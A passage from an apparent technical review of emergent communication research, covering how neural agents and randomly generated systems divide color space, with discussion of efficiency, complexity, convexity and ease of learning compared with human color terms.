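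Agents trained with REINFORCE produced the simplest codes. Among those trained with Gumbel-Softmax, complexity rose as the temperature increased from 1 to 5 to 10. The codes were clearly further from the efficiency limit only at a temperature of 10. Chaabouni and colleagues saw both trends continue at higher temperatures, but so few pairs learned the game at those temperatures that the results are hard to interpret.

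The REINFORCE results call for some caution. Pairs in this group failed so often that the researchers started 180 of them, compared with 60 at each temperature. Discarding the failures probably worked against the finding of low complexity, since it would tend to remove the crudest codes. A bigger problem is that the researchers gave these speakers a bonus for varying their words, a common way to keep learners exploring. They argue that the bonus could make codes more complex, which would make the low complexity more striking. But a speaker that varies its word for the same chip conveys less about that chip, which lowers the mutual information that defines complexity. The bonus could therefore have produced part of the difference. This problem does not affect the trend across the three temperatures.

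Larger speaker networks developed simpler codes, but only when the channel was discrete. The listener's size made no significant difference. If the codes were simple because the networks lacked the capacity for complex ones, larger networks should have developed more complex codes. The researchers suggest that getting information through a discrete channel is hard, and that a more capable speaker can play well while sending less of it.

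Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color naming is a general property of discrete communication and does not depend on constraints specific to human biology. The experiment supports this much better for low complexity than for efficiency. In the four-shade world, a code that gives one name to shades 1 and 3 and another to shades 2 and 4 is discrete and has one bit of complexity, but its accuracy is zero. A discrete channel can limit how many distinctions a code makes, but it can't determine whether the colors under one name are alike. In this experiment, the networks could get information about likeness from the minimum distance and from the CIELAB coordinates that both received.

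It is also unclear how the result would apply to people, who have no temperature setting to adjust. The researchers propose having people communicate through drawings, whistles or improvised gestures, which can vary continuously, and tracking their categories as the signals become more discrete.

### Entropy minimization

The suspicion about the channel came from earlier work by the same group. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) used games where the information a message must carry can be calculated exactly. In one, the speaker sees a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. The listener sees some of the digits and must produce the whole number. If the listener is missing three digits, a three-bit message is enough, although the speaker has 1,024 symbols and could send all eight digits.

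The pairs that learned the game sent little more than the missing digits. Similarly, when networks had to sort images of two handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes, the speaker mostly sent the class and left out the rest of what it could see. In both games, lower temperatures brought the messages closer to the minimum. Codes that began with more information than the task needed lost it during training, so the networks were not just starting with simple codes and stopping as soon as they worked.

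The one exception came when the listener already had the whole number and needed no message. The speaker's messages still carried considerable information, but the listener did just as well when the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the numbers, which showed that it had not been using them. Measuring how much information a speaker's messages carry about its input can therefore overstate how much the two networks communicate.

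Kharitonov and colleagues also tested whether the channel itself was the obstacle. They gave the images random labels, which the networks could learn only by memorizing, a task that requires sending a lot of information. Networks joined by a continuous connection learned nearly all the labels within 150 passes through the data. Pairs trained with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1 had still learned well under 20% of them after 200 passes. The researchers then added an extra layer either before or after the channel. As they had predicted, the layer's position mattered much more when the channel was nearly discrete, because extra capacity after a narrow channel helps little with memorizing.

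The pressure to send little information can lead networks to use words unlike human ones. Kharitonov and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni, in which networks learned to tell apart photographs from about 500 categories, such as cats and dogs. The networks' words reflected low-level properties of the images rather than these categories. Conveying one of 500 equally common categories takes about 9 bits, whereas comparing average brightness can separate most pairs of photographs with a few bits, so the pressure to send less does not favor words for the categories.

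### Departures from human categories

In the color game, the networks' categories were more recognizable than that. Chaabouni and colleagues describe the way the networks divide up the colors as "not radically different" from human languages and emphasize that both have largely convex categories. They concede in their supplement, however, that the categories "depart to some extent from those typically defined by human color naming", a passage that Carlsson and colleagues quote.

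Convexity is weak evidence that a naming system resembles human languages, because a convex category can be almost anywhere in color space. It is not strong evidence of efficiency either, since Imel and Zaslavsky prove that neither property entails the other.

The game also doesn't determine where the boundaries between color names fall. When the two chips in a round must be at least the median distance apart, a code wins every round if no two chips that far apart share a name. A great many codes meet this condition, and the reward doesn't favor the ones people use. Carlsson and colleagues offer a related explanation, that many efficient systems are unlike any human one.

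### What the discrimination reward leaves open

In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove that the two kinds of game differ in whether they require similar inputs to share a message. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are, on average, more similar than two inputs picked at random. They measure similarity by distance in the input space, which for colors would be CIELAB.

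For reconstruction, they take the squared distance between guess and target as the loss. The listener's best guess for a message m is then the average of everything the speaker uses it for, and the expected loss becomes

Σ P(m) Var[X | m],

where P(m) is how often the speaker sends m and the variance measures how spread out its targets are. This is also the quantity that k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, minimizes. Any code that scattered dissimilar things across the same message would do badly, so the best codes are always semantically consistent, provided that the speaker can produce a consistent code at all.

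In a discrimination game with one distractor, an ideal listener rules out any candidate that the speaker would have described differently. If both candidates fit the message, it has to guess. A code is then as good as possible when it minimizes

Σ P(m)²,

which is the probability that two things drawn at random share a message. Only the sizes of the categories appear in this formula. Codes do best when they use all their messages equally often, and assigning things to messages at random works as well as grouping them by likeness. That is why {1,2}/{3,4} and {1,3}/{2,4} tie when the distractor can be any of the other shades.

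Experiments with images supported much of this. Ben Zion and colleagues trained networks to send four-symbol messages about pictures of colored shapes and handwritten digits, with 40 distractors in the discrimination game. They measured how much the images behind each message varied and compared this with random reassignments that kept the same number of images per message. For the shapes, reconstruction codes had 48% less variation than the random ones and discrimination codes had 18% less. For the digits, the reductions were 64% and 31%. Although their messages were less consistent, the discrimination networks were better at picking a shape out of 41 candidates, succeeding 62% of the time compared with 32% for the reconstruction networks.

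Even the discrimination networks grouped similar images more than chance would, although their reward didn't require it. They also used far fewer messages than the theory favors. For the digits, they used about 400 of the 10,000 possible messages, compared with about 2,500 in the reconstruction game. The researchers don't explain this gap. It looks like the same tendency to send little information that Kharitonov and colleagues found.

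The proof assumes that distractors are independent of the target and that the listener can learn any rule, so it does not apply directly to the main color experiment, which set a minimum distance between target and distractors and used a very small listener. Changing how distractors are chosen can change which codes are best. In another version of the digit game, Ben Zion and colleagues always drew distractors showing a different digit from the target, and the messages then indicated the digit much more reliably. The minimum distance has a similar effect for colors, penalizing messages that confuse distant ones.

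But the minimum distance can't be the only source of compact categories, because the networks also developed highly efficient codes with random distractors. In that case the reward didn't depend on how similar the colors were, so the preference for compact categories must have come from the networks and their inputs. Networks tend to treat nearby inputs alike, and here "nearby" meant close in CIELAB, which already places colors together that people see as similar. A listener with five hidden units would also struggle to learn names scattered across color space. However, a small listener doesn't guarantee compact categories. Ben Zion and colleagues also construct a discrimination game in which the listener's responses can change only gradually, and the best code for it is still inconsistent.

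## Agents trained directly to balance complexity and accuracy

Training in the discrimination game did not directly reward simple codes or compact categories. Tucker, Levy and colleagues made low complexity and high accuracy explicit goals of training in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022). They objected that Chaabouni and colleagues could vary the complexity of their networks' codes only by changing the environment, for example by picking less similar distractors. An adjustable penalty would control complexity directly, and might also bring the codes closer to human language. Noga Zaslavsky, one of the four researchers, had led the work applying the Information Bottleneck to human color words.

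### Utility and informativeness

The researchers distinguish between utility and informativeness. A code's utility is how much it helps with a particular task, such as telling a target from a distractor. Its informativeness is how well a listener can recover what the speaker had in mind, whatever the listener then does with it. Informativeness equals accuracy in the Information Bottleneck model, up to a constant.

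Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, illustrate the difference with a passenger who has two words to tell an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. The task is to drive straight, and any angle within a certain range will do. The best two words for this task mean "straight" and "veering". But if the aim is to convey the actual angle as accurately as possible, each word should cover half the circle.

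Suppose all angles are equally likely and the acceptable range spans 20 of the 360 degrees. The passenger will nearly always say "veering", so the first code conveys only 0.31 bits about the angle on average, while the half-circle code conveys 1 bit. If the acceptable range narrows to 4 degrees, the first code conveys 0.09 bits, although it is still perfect for its task.

The half-circles can be useless for driving straight. If the line between them runs through the middle of the acceptable range, one word means "left" and the other "right", and the driver can't tell from either word whether the angle is acceptable. The same two words would work well for choosing whether to turn left or right.

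### How the speaker chooses a word

The method, called the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB), combines a technique for limiting how much information a network passes on with one for rounding the network's output to the nearest item on a learned list.

In the color game, the speaker receives the three CIELAB coordinates of a chip, with some random noise added. A small network converts them into a mean and a variance for each of 32 dimensions, which together describe a Gaussian cloud in a 32-dimensional space. The speaker draws a random point z from this cloud. It then compares z with a codebook of 330 points in the same space, each of which serves as a word, and sends the closest one:

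c = argmin ‖z − ζ‖², taken over all points ζ in the codebook.

Training adjusts the codebook along with the networks. Because z is random, the speaker may give the same color different names on different occasions, especially if the cloud crosses the boundary between two words.

The word then goes to a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the color, and to the listener, which chooses between the target and a distractor. In the 2025 version, the part of the listener that makes this choice uses the decoder's reconstruction.

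The words in a codebook have positions, like word embeddings (the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words), so some are closer together than others. A listener that receives a neighboring word by accident gets a similar input and will probably respond in a similar way. The usual alternative to a codebook is a one-hot code, in which each word is a separate slot on a list and any two words are equally different.

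Tucker and colleagues passed corrections from the listener back to the speaker using a standard approximation that treats a correction to the chosen word as a correction to z. When they repeated the color game with REINFORCE, which passes no such corrections, the results were similar but slightly worse.

### The training objective

The networks jointly maximize

λ_U E[U] − λ_I E[D(m‖m̂)] − λ_C I(M;W).

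Here U is the utility, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's meaning m and the reconstruction m̂, and I(M;W) is the complexity of the code. The three weights set how much each term counts. If only complexity counts, the speaker should say nothing. If only utility counts, the code may be useless for any other task, and if only accuracy counts, the speaker should describe everything in full detail.

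The last two terms are too hard to compute for large problems, so the researchers replaced them with upper bounds. They assumed that the speaker's uncertainty is Gaussian, which makes the gap at most half the squared distance between the color and its reconstruction, plus a constant. In practice, the accuracy term therefore penalizes squared distance in CIELAB. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that, for this same loss, the best codes group similar things together.

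The bound on complexity takes two steps:

I(M;W) ≤ I(M;Z) ≤ E[D(q(z|x)‖r(z))].

The first step holds because the speaker computes the word from z, so the word can't carry more information than z. In the second step, q(z|x) is the cloud for color x, and r is a fixed Gaussian centered at zero with a variance of 1 in every direction. The penalty measures how far each color's cloud differs from r. If the speaker uses r for every color, the penalty is zero, but the words no longer depend on the color.

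A one-dimensional example with two equally common colors and two words, one for each side of zero, shows the effect of the penalty. If the clouds are centered at 2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the speaker almost never sends the wrong word. Complexity is 1 bit and the penalty is 3.3 bits. If the centers move to 1 and −1, the speaker sends the wrong word about 2% of the time, complexity falls to 0.84 bits, and the penalty falls to 1.2 bits. Raising λ_C pulls the clouds toward zero until some overlap and their colors start to share words.

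This penalty does not determine the number of words, because equally good systems at any level of complexity can have vocabularies of different sizes. For example, a speaker could use several interchangeable words for red. The researchers therefore added a small penalty on the entropy of the words, which favors the system with the fewest words. They reported in 2025 that this term also made the naming systems more human-like at a given complexity. Two further terms keep the codebook and the speaker's points close together.

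The 2025 work also uses a categorical variant. Its speaker assigns each color a definite point and then picks a word at random, with words closer to that point more likely. The complexity penalty measures how far these word probabilities are from uniform, so it is zero when all words are equally likely. With a codebook of 330 words, a speaker that always used the same word would have a penalty of 8.4 bits, although its code has a complexity of 0. By itself, this penalty does not encourage the speaker to use fewer words.

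### Following the efficiency limit

For the main color experiment, the researchers set the variance of the speaker's noise to 64, matching the blur in the Information Bottleneck model. They set no minimum distance between the target and the distractor. According to the main text, they drew both from the need distribution that Zaslavsky's group had inferred from human color naming, but a figure caption in the supplement (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*) describes uniform draws.

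The weights on utility and accuracy stayed at 1 throughout. Each pair of networks trained for 50 epochs with no complexity penalty, then for another 40 while λ_C rose by 0.01 per epoch. The researchers ran this from five random starting points, and each run took about three minutes on a desktop computer.

As the penalty rose, the codes moved down along the efficiency limit, staying just below it, and covered the range of complexity found in the World Color Survey. Their average inefficiency was 0.03, compared with 0.18 for human languages.

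The vocabularies shrank along the way as categories such as yellow and orange merged. At low complexity, one speaker in the 2025 experiment used only five of its words, and its categories resembled those of Ifugao, a language of the Philippines. At higher complexity, it used more words and its categories resembled those of Chiquitano, spoken in Bolivia. Increasing the available vocabulary from 330 to 1,024 words made little difference.

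The networks started with complex codes and merged their categories, whereas in Zaslavsky's model of how color vocabularies evolve, categories split as languages become more complex. The researchers say the networks' changing codes repeat the evolution in that model, but the experiment does not show that a small vocabulary would grow in the same way.

To compare the codes with human languages, Tucker and colleagues found the closest code for each of the survey's 110 languages and averaged the gNID. Carlsson and colleagues did the reverse, finding the closest language for each machine code. Starting from the languages tests whether the machine codes cover the variety of human systems, but it does not penalize the networks for also producing codes unlike any language.

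| Year | Agents | Training goals | Average gNID from human languages | Inefficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | VQ-VIB | Utility, accuracy, complexity | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 2022 | One-hot | Utility, accuracy, complexity | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 2022 | VQ-VIB | Utility only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 2025 | VQ-VIB | Utility, accuracy, complexity | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 2025 | One-hot | Utility only | 0.42 | 0.06 |
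| 2025 | VQ-VAE | Utility only | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| | Computed optimal systems | | 0.18 | 0 |

VQ-VAE is the older codebook method on which VQ-VIB builds. It has no random cloud and no complexity penalty.

The training goals, rather than the codebook, seem to explain why the agents' categories resemble human ones. In 2022, one-hot agents trained with all three goals matched human languages as well as the VQ-VIB agents did. The one-hot agents in the 2025 results did much worse, but they lacked two of those goals as well as the codebook.

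The codebook did help in the game itself, where VQ-VIB pairs were better at picking the target than one-hot pairs of the same complexity. The researchers credit the arrangement of the words. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), found that the distance between two words in the codebook closely tracked the distance between their colors, with an r² of 0.97. One-hot words still reached 0.76, presumably because colors that share a word tend to be close together.

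At higher complexity, the words formed a circle of hues with black and white in the middle. The researchers note that a hue circle also appears when people judge how similar color words are, and suggest that VQ-VIB might help explain how such representations arise. However, the same circle exists in CIELAB. The speaker received CIELAB coordinates and the decoder had to reproduce them, so the networks could have copied the circle from their input.

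In another version of the game, the speaker also saw the distractor. The speaker then made finer distinctions among oranges and yellows when the distractor was orange, and among purples when it was purple. The researchers had no human naming data for this version, so they could not test whether people would divide the colors the same way.

### Navigation

Tucker and colleagues also tried the method on a navigation task. The speaker saw a target location on a two-dimensional map and could send one word at the start. The listener had to move to the target without seeing it, and both agents lost reward in proportion to the listener's distance from it. In one version the target was one of nine fixed points, and in another it could be anywhere on the map.

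A greater weight on accuracy made the networks learn faster and receive more reward. One likely reason is that the speaker could receive corrections from the decoder, whereas the reinforcement-learning algorithm passed it none from the listener. A higher complexity penalty led the speaker to divide the map into fewer, larger regions. Words for nearby regions were also close together in the codebook.

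Pairs of agents that began with 100 words and gradually simplified their code earned more reward than pairs that had only nine words from the start. This was true even when their codes carried less than 3.2 bits, the most that nine words can carry. With 100 words, VQ-VIB did almost as well as a speaker that could send continuous numbers, and better than the other discrete methods.

This experiment shows that the method works beyond naming games, but it is a weak test of the difference between utility and accuracy. Conveying the target's location improved both the reward and the accuracy term, so the two goals mostly overlapped.

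### Training on the measure used for scoring

The color networks learned to optimize bounds on the same quantities that the researchers later used to score them. Training and scoring also used the same CIELAB color space, the same amount of blur and, according to the main text, the same need distribution. The low inefficiency therefore shows mainly that the training worked, which was not guaranteed because the bounds can be loose and networks can get stuck on poor codes. It does not show that networks trained on an ordinary task would develop similar codes.

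The agents trained only for utility are better evidence on that question. Their inefficiency was at most 0.11, lower than the human average, so an ordinary discrimination task was enough to produce efficient codes, as Chaabouni and colleagues had found. But these agents' codes were much less like human languages than the codes of agents trained for all three goals.

Part of this difference may come from complexity. In the supplement, Tucker and colleagues report that without a complexity penalty, VQ-VIB agents settled at an accuracy of about 3.5 bits, regardless of the weight on accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed complexity, and no language in the survey has a complexity above 2.65 bits. These agents therefore made finer distinctions than any of the languages, which would raise the gNID even if their boundaries were in sensible places. The agents trained with a rising penalty passed through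 the whole range of complexity found in human languages, producing many codes from which to pick the closest match.

The 2025 comparison partly answers this objection. The researchers varied the complexity of the utility-only agents' codes by giving them codebooks of different sizes, and the average gNID was still about 0.4. Human-like categories seem to require something the discrimination task lacked. It need not be an explicit complexity penalty, since other researchers have obtained human-like systems without one.

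The networks also did not need a complexity penalty to stop them from naming every chip separately, although separate names would have given them the best possible accuracy. One-hot agents reached a complexity of only about 2.3 bits when trained for utility alone, and 3.0 bits when accuracy had a weight of 1. The researchers applied a small complexity penalty for the first 30 epochs, because these agents often failed to learn without it, and then removed it. These results fit the earlier evidence that learning through a discrete channel keeps codes simple.

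Tucker and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that human-like communication may depend on combining utility with efficiency. For color, the evidence that utility adds anything is weak. The agents' average gNID was 0.16, compared with 0.18 for optimal systems computed without utility. The 0.18 matches the figure Zaslavsky and colleagues reported in 2018, when they paired each language with the optimal system at its own value of β. If it is the same figure, the comparison favored the agents, because only they were chosen by searching for the closest match. Training the same networks with the weight on utility set to 0 would be a cleaner test. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (2024), which used photographs, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues found the closest match to English with 98% of the weight on accuracy and only 0.5% on utility.

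It is also unclear how people could optimize accuracy in this sense. The networks learn from the exact difference between a color and its reconstruction, but speakers can't observe what a listener has in mind. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest studying agents that use the same words for many tasks. In the driving example, "straight" and "veering" would no longer be enough if the passenger also had to tell the driver which way to turn. Having many tasks might thus create pressure for accuracy even if accuracy isn't part of the training objective.

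### A tool for designing machine communication

The method could be useful even if human languages evolved in some other way. Agents trained only for utility can be slow to learn, and people may find their codes hard to interpret. Engineers who want machines to work with people could reward accuracy to speed up learning, and adjust the complexity penalty until the machines make about as many distinctions as people do. According to the 2022 workshop paper, a robot could adapt to a particular human partner this way with a small amount of labeled data.

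Peng, Tucker and colleagues, in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023), tested whether people can choose the right level of complexity for a task. They trained networks to sort images of clothing into ten classes and saved versions that made finer or coarser distinctions. They asked 80 people which of four versions would best suit the simpler task of sorting the images into tops, shoes and everything else. Some participants saw images of what each codebook entry represented, while others saw only a graph of the network's reconstruction error.

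Among people who saw images from the categorical variant, 55% chose the best version, compared with 10% of those who saw its error graph. Guessing would have given 25%. People who saw images from the original VQ-VIB, used in the 2022 color experiment, did no better than chance.

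## Randomly generated color systems that are efficient but unlike human ones

When Tucker and colleagues trained agents for accuracy and low complexity, the agents' color categories came close to those of human languages. Carlsson and colleagues tested whether every efficient color naming system resembles human ones, without training any agents. They generated naming systems at random, kept those about as complex as human ones, and checked how efficient they were and whether any real language resembled them.

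### Categories around random prototypes

Each random system has between 3 and 10 words. For every word, the researchers picked a random chip as its prototype, or central example. The probability that a speaker uses word w for chip c is then proportional to

exp(−η‖x_c − x_w‖²),

where x_c and x_w are the CIELAB positions of the chip and the prototype. A chip usually gets the name of the closest prototype, and η controls how sharp the boundaries are. The researchers drew η at random from between 0.001 and 0.005 for each system and used the same value for all its words. Suppose a chip is 10 units from one prototype, 30 from another and very far from the rest. At the lowest η, speakers use the closer word 69% of the time, and at the highest they use it 98% of the time.

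In this procedure, the researchers used the World Color Survey only to discard systems whose complexity fell outside the human range. They kept 100 systems for each number of words, 800 in total.

All of these systems were close to the efficiency limit. Their median inefficiency was 0.09 bits, compared with an average of 0.18 bits for human languages. A statistical test confirmed that the random systems tended to be more efficient than the surveyed languages.

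To decide which systems were unlike human ones, Carlsson and colleagues started with three languages: Bété and Dyimini, from Côte d'Ivoire, and Colorado (or Tsafiki), from Ecuador. For each, they chose a randomly generated system of similar complexity that divided the colors quite differently and was even further from every other surveyed language. They used the smallest gNID among the three pairs, 0.29, as the threshold.

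Of the 800 random systems, 38% were at least that far from every language in the survey. Their average gNID from the closest language was 0.38, and their complexity ranged from 0.86 to 2.26 bits. They were more efficient than the human languages and, if anything, slightly more efficient than the random systems that did resemble a language.

### Why random placement works so well

It may seem surprising that prototypes chosen by chance produce such efficient systems. Much of the reason is probably that the formula for the categories already has nearly the form that an optimal system needs. Imel and Zaslavsky give the condition that every optimal system satisfies:

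q(w|m) = [q(w)/Z] exp(−βD[m‖m_w]).

Here m is the speaker's meaning, m_w is the listener's reconstruction on hearing word w, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The speaker should usually name each meaning with the word whose reconstruction is closest to it, but sometimes use other words.

If the listener's reconstruction for each word is roughly a Gaussian of width s centered on the prototype, the divergence grows as d²/(2s²), where d is the distance from the chip to the prototype. Apart from the factor q(w), which favors common words, this gives the formula for the random systems, with η = β/(2s²). Human color systems correspond to values of β just above 1, so the range of η matches Gaussians about 10 to 22 CIELAB units wide. That is a plausible size for a color category, since it is smaller than the spread of the whole set of chips.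 The random systems therefore have about the right kind of category, and only the categories' locations are random.

Soft boundaries help make these categories efficient. For the four shades on a circle, {1,2}/{3,4} with sharp boundaries has an inefficiency of 0.06 bits. If speakers use the wrong word a tenth of the time, complexity falls from 1 bit to 0.53 and accuracy falls from 0.19 to 0.12. The greatest accuracy possible at 0.53 bits is 0.13, so the inefficiency drops to 0.01, even though the speakers communicate less.

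### Efficient systems that have nothing in common

The four shades also show that efficiency can't determine where the boundaries go, since {2,3}/{4,1} is exactly as efficient as {1,2}/{3,4}. Knowing that a shade belongs to {1,2} doesn't help predict its word in the other system, because shade 1 is in {4,1} and shade 2 is in {2,3}. The NID between the two systems is therefore 1, the maximum.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | NID from {1,2}/{3,4} |
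|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}/{3,4} | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| {2,3}/{4,1} | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| {1,3}/{2,4} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By NID, {1,2}/{3,4} is as different from its equally efficient twin as it is from the system that pairs opposites and conveys nothing.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out in their 2026 review that the complexity of a sharply bounded system depends only on how often speakers use each word, so all three systems are equally complex. Accuracy depends on which shades share a word, wherever they are on the circle.

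Carlsson and colleagues explain the variety of efficient systems by noting that the Information Bottleneck is a non-convex optimization problem. ("Convex" has a different meaning here than in "convex category".) In a convex problem where lower scores are better, blending two solutions never gives a worse score than the average of their scores, so there can't be two separate optima with worse solutions between them. A non-convex problem can have such optima, and a search that takes only small improving steps may end at either one.

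For example, with the four shades, only two words and β = 8, both {1,2}/{3,4} and {2,3}/{4,1} score −0.51 on the objective I(M;W) − βI(W;U), where lower is better. In an even blend of the two, shades 2 and 4 keep their words, while shades 1 and 3 get each word half the time. This halves both complexity and accuracy, and the score rises to −0.25. To switch from one system to the other, speakers would have to accept worse communication for a while, and the new system would score no better than the old one.

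Exact ties like this require perfect symmetry. In color naming, the irregular shape of color space and differences in how often people need each color can break them. But near-ties are enough to explain the random systems, because human languages are not exactly optimal either. Any system within 0.18 bits of the limit is at least as efficient as the average language, and many different ways of dividing the colors fall within that range.

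This is compatible with the earlier finding that optimal systems mostly resemble human ones. Researchers usually compute the limit with reverse deterministic annealing, as Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld did. The method starts at a high β, where nearly every chip has its own word, and lowers β in small steps, starting each search from the previous solution. This produces a single chain of related systems. The chain leaves out systems that score almost as well but have different categories, so comparing human languages with it can't show how many such systems exist.

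### Convexity as the missing ingredient

If many color systems are efficient, another property might distinguish the human ones. Convexity is an obvious candidate. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has long argued that the categories expressed by simple words are convex regions of a conceptual space, and Gerhard Jäger found that the color categories in the World Color Survey largely fit this description.

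To score convexity, researchers first give each chip its most common name, which turns a probabilistic system into one with sharp boundaries. They then find each category's convex hull, the smallest convex region of CIELAB that contains all its chips. The score for a word is the number of chips in its category divided by the number of chips in the hull. The score for the whole system is the average over words, weighted by category size:

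Σ |w| × (|w| / |hull(w)|) / Σ |w|.

For example, if a category has 20 chips and its hull also contains 5 chips with other names, the word scores 0.8. If the only other category has 30 chips and its hull contains no chips with other names, the system scores 0.92. A perfectly convex system scores 1.

Imel and Zaslavsky prefer to say that this score measures how consistent the naming data are with convexity, and they object to calling it a degree of convexity. A perfect score on the surveyed chips doesn't prove that the underlying category is convex, since colors between the chips might have other names. A convex category can also score below 1 because of noise in the naming data.

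Convexity rules out some bad systems. On the circle, it excludes {1,3}/{2,4} because neither pair of opposites contains the shades between them. But it allows both {1,2}/{3,4} and {2,3}/{4,1}, so it can't be used to choose between them. It also can't be used to favor human color systems over the random ones. Carlsson and colleagues found that the random systems were slightly more convex than the human languages, perhaps because of noise in the survey.

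Convexity also doesn't guarantee efficiency. Imel and Zaslavsky prove that for any convex system there is a need distribution under which it is useless. If people only talk about colors inside one of its categories, they will always use the same word, which conveys no information. Another convex system with k words could divide those colors evenly and convey log₂ k bits. As they acknowledge, the proof is limited because a system that always produces the same word also has a complexity of 0, which makes it technically efficient by the Information Bottleneck measure.

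They therefore also searched for inefficient convex systems under the usual color model. One method chose a few chips as prototypes and gave every other chip the name of its closest prototype, which always produces convex categories. It then repeatedly replaced prototypes with others that made communication less accurate. A second method started with a word for every chip and repeatedly merged whichever categories would leave the least accurate system. The two methods produced 971,525 perfectly convex systems. Many were far from the efficiency limit, although systems built from randomly chosen prototypes usually do well.

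Convexity also adds little to efficiency in identifying human languages. Imel and Zaslavsky trained simple classifiers to tell a real language from a copy of it rotated around the hue axis. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit for which 0 is perfect, was −309 with efficiency alone, −4,010 with convexity alone, and −288 with both.

The strength of the link between convexity and efficiency depends on which systems are compared. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld extended the convexity score to probabilistic categories and compared optimal and human systems with partly shuffled versions of them. Convexity had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy but only 0.30 with closeness to the efficiency limit. Alexey Koshevoy and Jakub Szymanik had found a much stronger link with efficiency, but according to Imel and Zaslavsky, the earlier sample left out convex systems far from the limit.

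### Ease of learning

People might still have convex categories because such categories are easier to learn. In *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2020) propose that word meanings across languages share certain properties because meanings with those properties are easier to learn, and that languages are more likely to have words for them.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generated 300 artificial color systems with seven categories each, ranging from compact to badly scattered. They trained a small neural network on examples from each system, using the CIELAB coordinates of 1,331 colors. The network's accuracy correlated with the system's convexity at 0.71, and convexity explained far more of the variation in accuracy than the other properties they tested, such as the sizes of the largest and smallest categories. They concluded that more convex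 systems are easier to learn.

This could explain why human categories are compact, but not why languages have some compact categories rather than others, because the experiment mainly compared more convex systems with less convex ones. Carlsson and colleagues instead compared three kinds of highly convex system: human languages, their random systems and a new set that divided colors by hue alone.

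The hue-only systems divide the color chart into vertical strips of roughly equal size. With three words, each word covers about a third of the hues at every level of lightness. A pale pink and a dark maroon could share a name, and two nearly black chips could have different names because one is slightly red and the other slightly blue. These systems were not designed to be efficient or human-like.

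To measure ease of learning, the researchers trained a network on 300 chips and their names, drawn with repetition from the full set of 330. The network would therefore see at most about 60% of the set on average and had to generalize to the rest. They then measured the gNID between the learned system and the original, averaged over ten runs. The random and hue-only systems were at least as easy to learn as the human ones, but the hue-only systems were not especially efficient.

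The hue-only systems show that a system can be convex and easy to learn without being very efficient. The size of their disadvantage is harder to interpret, because they had perfectly sharp boundaries and the random systems did not. In the four-shade example, sharp boundaries alone account for most of the inefficiency. Testing hue-only systems with soft boundaries would show how much of their inefficiency comes from ignoring lightness.

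The random systems pose a bigger problem for the learning explanation. As a group, they were convex, easy to learn and efficient, yet more than a third were unlike any language in the survey. However, the comparison pooled all the random systems, so those unlike human languages may have been harder to learn than the others. If they were, ease of learning could still help explain why people don't use them. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite 2025 work in which Igor Douven compared only convex systems and found that some features of the natural ones affected learning. Even a slight learning advantage could matter if it builds up over generations of learners.

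### Color space, noise and the threshold

Although the systems are randomly generated, their categories are compact in CIELAB, a model of human color vision, and their prototypes come from the same chart that researchers used when interviewing speakers. This probably helps explain why 62% of the random systems fell within the threshold distance of some language.

The random systems are based on human color vision, which strengthens the main result in one respect, because even systems built this way can be efficient without having human categories. This basis also makes them a demanding baseline for other experiments. If trained agents resemble human languages more closely than the random systems do, compact categories in CIELAB can't be the whole reason.

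The result is also consistent with the finding that 93% of the survey's languages are more efficient than all their rotated copies. A language can be more efficient than its own copies and still be less efficient than a system with different categories. Rotation can make a language's categories fit color space badly, whereas the random systems' categories are designed to fit it.

Noise in the survey could make human languages look less efficient than they are, because researchers interviewed only about 24 speakers of each. Suppose every speaker is equally likely to call two neighboring chips by either of two names. The speakers might still split 14 to 10 on one chip and 9 to 15 on the other by chance, and the complexity formula counts that difference as information about the chips. With 24 speakers, this noise adds about 0.03 bits to the measured complexity where two words compete and 0.09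 where four do. It adds less to the measured accuracy, because the blur averages over neighboring chips. The random systems have exact probabilities, so their scores don't include this noise.

An overestimate of this size could account for some of the roughly 0.09-bit gap between human and random systems, but probably not all of it, since speakers largely agree on many chips. Noise can also have the opposite effect, as in the four-shade example, where occasional wrong words brought the system closer to the limit. A fairer comparison would draw 24 simulated speakers from each random system and score the results as the survey was scored. But even if the gap disappeared, the random systems would still be as efficient as human languages, which is enough to show that efficiency alone doesn't produce human categories.

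The 38% figure is less secure because it depends on a threshold taken from three examples. That threshold, a gNID of 0.29, can also reflect a fairly small disagreement. If a language has two equally large categories with sharp boundaries, swapping one chip in twenty between them produces a gNID that large. With four such categories, it takes about one chip in seven, if each category loses the same share to a single neighbor. However, a random system had to be this far from all 110 languages to count as dissimilar, and the average distance in that group was well above the threshold.

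A more natural cutoff would be based on the distance from each human language to its nearest neighbor in the survey. If many languages are 0.29 or more from their nearest neighbor, a random system at that distance could pass for an unrecorded language. The broader claim does not depend on the exact cutoff. Carlsson and colleagues then used the 302 dissimilar systems as starting points for a process of learning and communication that made them more human-like.

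## Agents that learn from earlier generations and then communicate

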